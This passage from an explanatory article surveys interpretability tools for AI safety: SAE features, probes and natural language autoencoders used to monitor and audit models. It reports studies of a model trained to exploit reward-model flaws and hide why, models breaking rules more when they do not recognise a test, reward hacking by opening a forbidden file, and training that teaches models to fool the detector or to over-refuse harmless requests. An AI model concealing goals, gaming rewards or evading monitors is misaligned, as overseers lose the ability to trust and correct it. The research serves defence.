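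Absorption occurred in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active per token. The measured rates are probably too low, because the team counted only cases in which the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes over. But the team measured absorption only for spelling, which may be unusually prone to it, since every word has a first letter and many common words have a feature of their own.

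### When misbehaviour is rare

False alarms are a separate problem, and they become serious when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of the bad ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, would be correct.

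Catching every bad conversation would raise this share only to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500. Scores from balanced tests don't reflect how rare bad conversations are. A detector that is right 90% of the time on both bad and harmless examples has an F1 score of 0.90 on a test with equal numbers of each, but on this traffic fewer than one in 1,000 of its alarms would be right.

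A developer can accept many false alarms if each one only triggers a further check. If a second monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both monitors would raise about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones, so 47% of the alarms they agreed on would be true. But two monitors that read the same activation would probably share many of their mistakes, so the second would help less.

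### Features and probes as detectors of harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE features with ordinary probes as detectors of users' harmful intent. They expected features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn quirks of its training examples than a probe trained on the whole activation.

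They used the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with harmful requests from one public dataset and ordinary instructions from another. They disguised some of the harmful requests with four jailbreaks. They also placed some harmful text inside innocuous requests, such as asking only how many words it contained. The test on unfamiliar data used different sources, two other jailbreaks and other innocuous requests, such as repeating the text in capitals. It also included prompts that sound toxic but aren't.

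The ordinary probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and more than 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single feature separated even the training examples well. Probes that combined up to a few dozen features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

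Even a probe that used the SAE's entire reconstruction did worse than one trained on the original activation, because the SAE had discarded useful information. The loss mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, where monitoring matters most. With the published Gemma Scope SAE, the AUC was lower by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

A difference of 0.048 in AUC can be large when misbehaviour is rare. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.999 could catch 74% of harmful prompts while flagging one harmless prompt in 10,000. A detector with an AUC of 0.951 would catch about 8%. These percentages are only an illustration, because a test with 3,850 unfamiliar prompts is too small to measure such a low false-alarm rate for either detector.

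Smith and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may lack some of the features needed. A probe may also pick features for irrelevant quirks as easily as features for harmful intent. The team chose features using labelled examples, which probably gave them a better chance than searching the catalogue would have. On AxBench, features chosen that way detected concepts much better than features chosen by their labels.

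The features did help the researchers find a fault in their data. One feature that separated the two datasets well seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. Cleaning the data also helped the ordinary probes, so the comparison slightly favours them. The team still thinks SAEs are useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, though Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on faulty datasets without SAEs.

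Smith and colleagues did not consider the experiment decisive by itself, but together with other teams' disappointing results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, it led them to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They recommend ordinary probes as a way to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour that takes little computation. According to Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Anthropic was using probes by November 2026 to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. The article is evidence that a developer finds probes worth running, but it gives no error rates, so it does not show how much trouble they catch.

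### An audit of a model with a planted objective

To measure whether a tool gives auditors good leads, researchers need a model with a hidden behaviour they already know about. Marks and colleagues built one in 2025 by training a Claude model to exploit flaws in its *reward model*, the system that scores a model's answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. To succeed, an auditor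 must find that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models. Noticing a habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, is not enough.

In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the Oxford documents and failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the successful SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. In a real audit, nobody would know which documents to include in the training text.

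They therefore trained a new SAE on generic text and gave it to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The SAE did not reliably improve the agent's success rate in any setup. It had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but the agent found no feature for reward-model bias, the idea that connects these habits.

When agents could search the original training text, they did well without any interpretability tool, because a search for "reward model" led almost immediately to the Oxford documents. Agents that could also search data from later training stages did worse. They mostly searched the later data, apparently because they assumed misalignment starts late in training.

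SAE features were more useful for checking a specific explanation during Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The auditors gave the model a sum with the answer 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The auditors then used gradients to estimate each feature's influence on the answer. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, before the calculator had returned anything, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the calculator's output. The model had apparently worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The auditors already had an explanation to test, and they combined the labels with an estimate of causal influence.

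### Describing activations without a catalogue

The explanation they were testing came from a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026. An NLA represents an activation as a passage of ordinary text instead of a few entries from a fixed list, so a concept doesn't need its own feature or label.

It consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

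L = ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²,

where h is the activation, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Before this training, both models practise on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without the practice the verbalizer produces nonsense. The reconstructor improves by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that the early descriptions aren't insightful and become more informative as reconstruction improves. The finished NLAs reconstructed 60% to 80% of the variance.

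The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that, on the model with the planted objective, agents with an NLA but no access to training data found the underlying cause in 12% of runs. Agents that could only talk to the model or use an SAE almost never did. The NLA helped agents connect a habit to reward-model bias but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. A 12% success rate would be far too low for a monitor, but auditors can run an agent many times and check what it reports.

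The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the Oxford documents. Its mentions of the Oxford paper may therefore come from that training as well as from the activation. This doesn't matter much to an auditor who wants leads, but it weakens the claim that the description shows what the model was representing at that moment.

Nothing in the loss requires a description to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

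- **Rewording:** They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the two models were probably not exchanging information through a hidden code.
- **Known content:** They checked whether descriptions contained information that the activation should hold, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it. The results improved with training, sometimes only a little. On one classification test, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.
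- **Claims about the text:** Descriptions often include invented details. The Decoder reports that general themes are right about 64% of the time and specific quotes or numbers 24% of the time. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable.
- **Editing:** They changed words in a description, rebuilt activations from the old and new versions, and steered with the difference.

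Editing the description is the closest equivalent to testing a label by steering. In the rhyming couplet about a rabbit, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words. The model then ended its rhyme differently in about half of the attempts.

In a second test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and steered at that token. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and the edit worked better than a random vector. Because the edit didn't mention odd numbers, the result is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer.

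These checks support the descriptions on average, but an auditor has to judge one claim at a time. The auditor can read the text to check a claim that it mentions a certain king, but not to check a claim about what the model is planning. Anthropic's auditors therefore followed up with other methods. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with answers in the original language.

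### Finding out whether a model recognises a test

An audit is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The Decoder describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the rate of covert rule-breaking rose when researchers removed signs of test awareness from a model's written reasoning, and fell when they added such signs. Anthropic saw similar behaviour in tests of Opus 4.6 and earlier models. Some test awareness never appears in the written reasoning, so developers want to measure and suppress it inside the model.

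Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to measure how often Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested. They took the NLA's descriptions at 50 random tokens in each answer and counted the answer as aware if any of them described the situation as a test. More than 5% of answers were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

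To check that the measure tracks test awareness, the researchers rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the changes were within the noise. They also steered the model towards and away from test awareness, and the measure rose and fell accordingly. The steering result is weaker evidence, because steering puts the concept into the activations that the NLA then describes. It shows that the NLA can pick up the steered concept, but not that it detects awareness that arises naturally. In the evaluation where the model most often wrote that it suspected a test, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness than the model's written reasoning did.

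The steering used vectors that Anthropic's team had computed during the Opus 4.6 audit, not a labelled feature. The team derived them from the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matching prompt without that statement. They steered away from awareness of being tested in nine alignment evaluations. In six, the model showed almost no such awareness even before steering. In the other three, both the stated awareness and the awareness measured by the NLA fell steadily as the steering became stronger.

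A model might behave worse after this kind of steering because its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test, or because the steering weakened refusals directly, as vectors against over-refusal did when they made models easier to jailbreak. A comparison with random vectors can't rule out a side effect specific to the awareness vector, so an auditor would also need to measure refusals in situations where awareness has no effect.

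A finding from a labelled feature or an NLA can therefore be useful evidence in an audit once someone has confirmed it another way. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because feature catalogues are incomplete and absorption can keep even the right feature from activating.

### Rewarding a model through its internal signals

Developers can also try to prevent bad behaviour by making an internal signal part of the reward during training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this at Goodfire on models with up to 32 billion parameters, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Booth puts these models at roughly 1/300th the size of the most advanced systems.

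Their main test concerned *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It knew only a range for the target, while a second file contained the exact number, and the instructions told the model not to open that file. The researchers calculated how strongly each attempt activated a direction for cheating and subtracted a multiple of this from the reward:

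new reward = task reward − λ · (cheating score).

They measured the score relative to other attempts at the same task. They took the direction either from a probe trained on permitted and forbidden actions or from the difference in means between honest and dishonest solutions to other programming tasks. They then tested the trained models on chess puzzles, where a different forbidden file contained the best move.

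| | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with the cheating score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number task: opened the forbidden file | about 15% | 100% | almost never |
| Number task: solved honestly | – | 0% | 96% to 98% |
| Chess: opened the forbidden file | 30% | 99% | at most 0.4% |
| Chess: solved honestly | 26% | 1% | 48% to 71% |

Using a random direction instead of the cheating direction brought no improvement, so the improvement depended on the cheating direction. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three training runs.

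The number task was easy to solve honestly because the target was always the lowest number in the given range. A model that discovered this could get the full reward without cheating. If a task were much harder to solve honestly, the reward would keep reinforcing any form of cheating that the score did not detect. The researchers also knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to prevent and had examples of it.

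In another test, Fel and colleagues worked with a stage of training in which OLMo 3, an open model, learns from pairs of better and worse answers and also becomes more sycophantic. A language model classified fewer than 1% of the answers as sycophantic, and removing suspicious pairs hardly helped. They instead penalised OLMo 3 when its preference for one answer over another depended on a direction for sycophancy. This kept sycophancy close to its earlier level and preserved most of the training's benefits.

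Claude Sonnet 5 labelled this direction from the tokens that most activated it, and most of the labels concerned formatting and sentence boundaries. Labels about agreement appeared only in the first eight layers, so a search of the labels for "sycophancy" could have missed the direction.

### Whether the detector survives the training

The main objection to such training is that a model may learn to satisfy the detector instead of changing its behaviour. Many researchers have avoided the method for this reason. Let q be the detector's score for an answer y, and π the probability that the model writes that answer. The average score changes during training according to

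∇E[q] = E[q · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇q].

The first term changes how likely the model is to write each answer. The second changes the activations that an answer produces, so the same harmful answer can get a lower score. Researchers can leave out the second term by treating the score as a fixed number when they update the model, or by computing the score with a separate, frozen model.

Fel and colleagues tested how well the original detectors worked after each kind of training. The first row shows accuracy and the second shows AUC. A detector no better than chance would score 0.5 on either measure.

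| Behaviour detected | Original detector before training | After training with the score as a reward only | After training that also changed the scored activations | New probe after that training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

In the experiments on harmful answers, which used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, longer training through the detector made it perform worse than chance. After 400 updates on Mistral, the detector's AUC was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. The activations still contained information about which answers were harmful, but in a form that the original detector scored wrongly.

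Leaving out the second term protected the detector, but the models' answers sometimes still got worse. When a frozen model supplied the score, harmfulness fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 on a standard test, but the trained models also refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests. After much longer training, they wrote long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the detector scored as harmless, so a developer watching only the detector would have thought the training had succeeded.

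The tests on the forbidden file are also limited because they used attempts written by the original model. The researchers ran these attempts through the trained model and checked whether the probe could still detect the forbidden actions. This is a fair test of whether the trained model still represents the old way of cheating, but not of whether the probe would detect a new way that the model had learned in order to avoid the penalty.

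A new probe may not always recover the signal either. In a small artificial network, the researchers repeatedly located the direction for an unwanted concept and removed it. With 20 or more training steps between removals, the concept returned and a new linear probe could detect it. With 10 or fewer, the concept persisted in combination with other concepts, and linear probes found almost nothing. The network still used the concept, and a more flexible detector could read it almost perfectly. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their mostly favourable results will hold for the largest models and training runs.

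The researchers used labelled SAE features in only a few experiments, all with image models. In the most practical one, a classifier had to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays, but every patient with a collapsed lung in the training images also had a chest drain. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the 120 features that best separated the two groups and rated how likely each was to reflect something other than the disease. The researchers used labels such as "chest drain" and "ECG electrode leads" to find a set of directions that the classifier should ignore.

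Accuracy on the worst-classified group of patients rose from 33% to about 56%, the level achieved by training on balanced images, and in several cases it rose higher. Nobody had to name the drain in advance. However, each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

The labels in the X-ray experiment only had to identify suspicious features, and the researchers could check the result against the patients' diagnoses. The SAE also belonged to an image encoder that stayed frozen, so training could not make the labels out of date. A developer who penalised a language model for activating a "deception" feature would have neither advantage. Training could change when the feature is active, as fine-tuning does in chat models, so the developer would have to check the label again. That would require examples of the trained model deceiving someone,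 which are equally hard to collect whether the training has worked or the model has learned to hide its deception.
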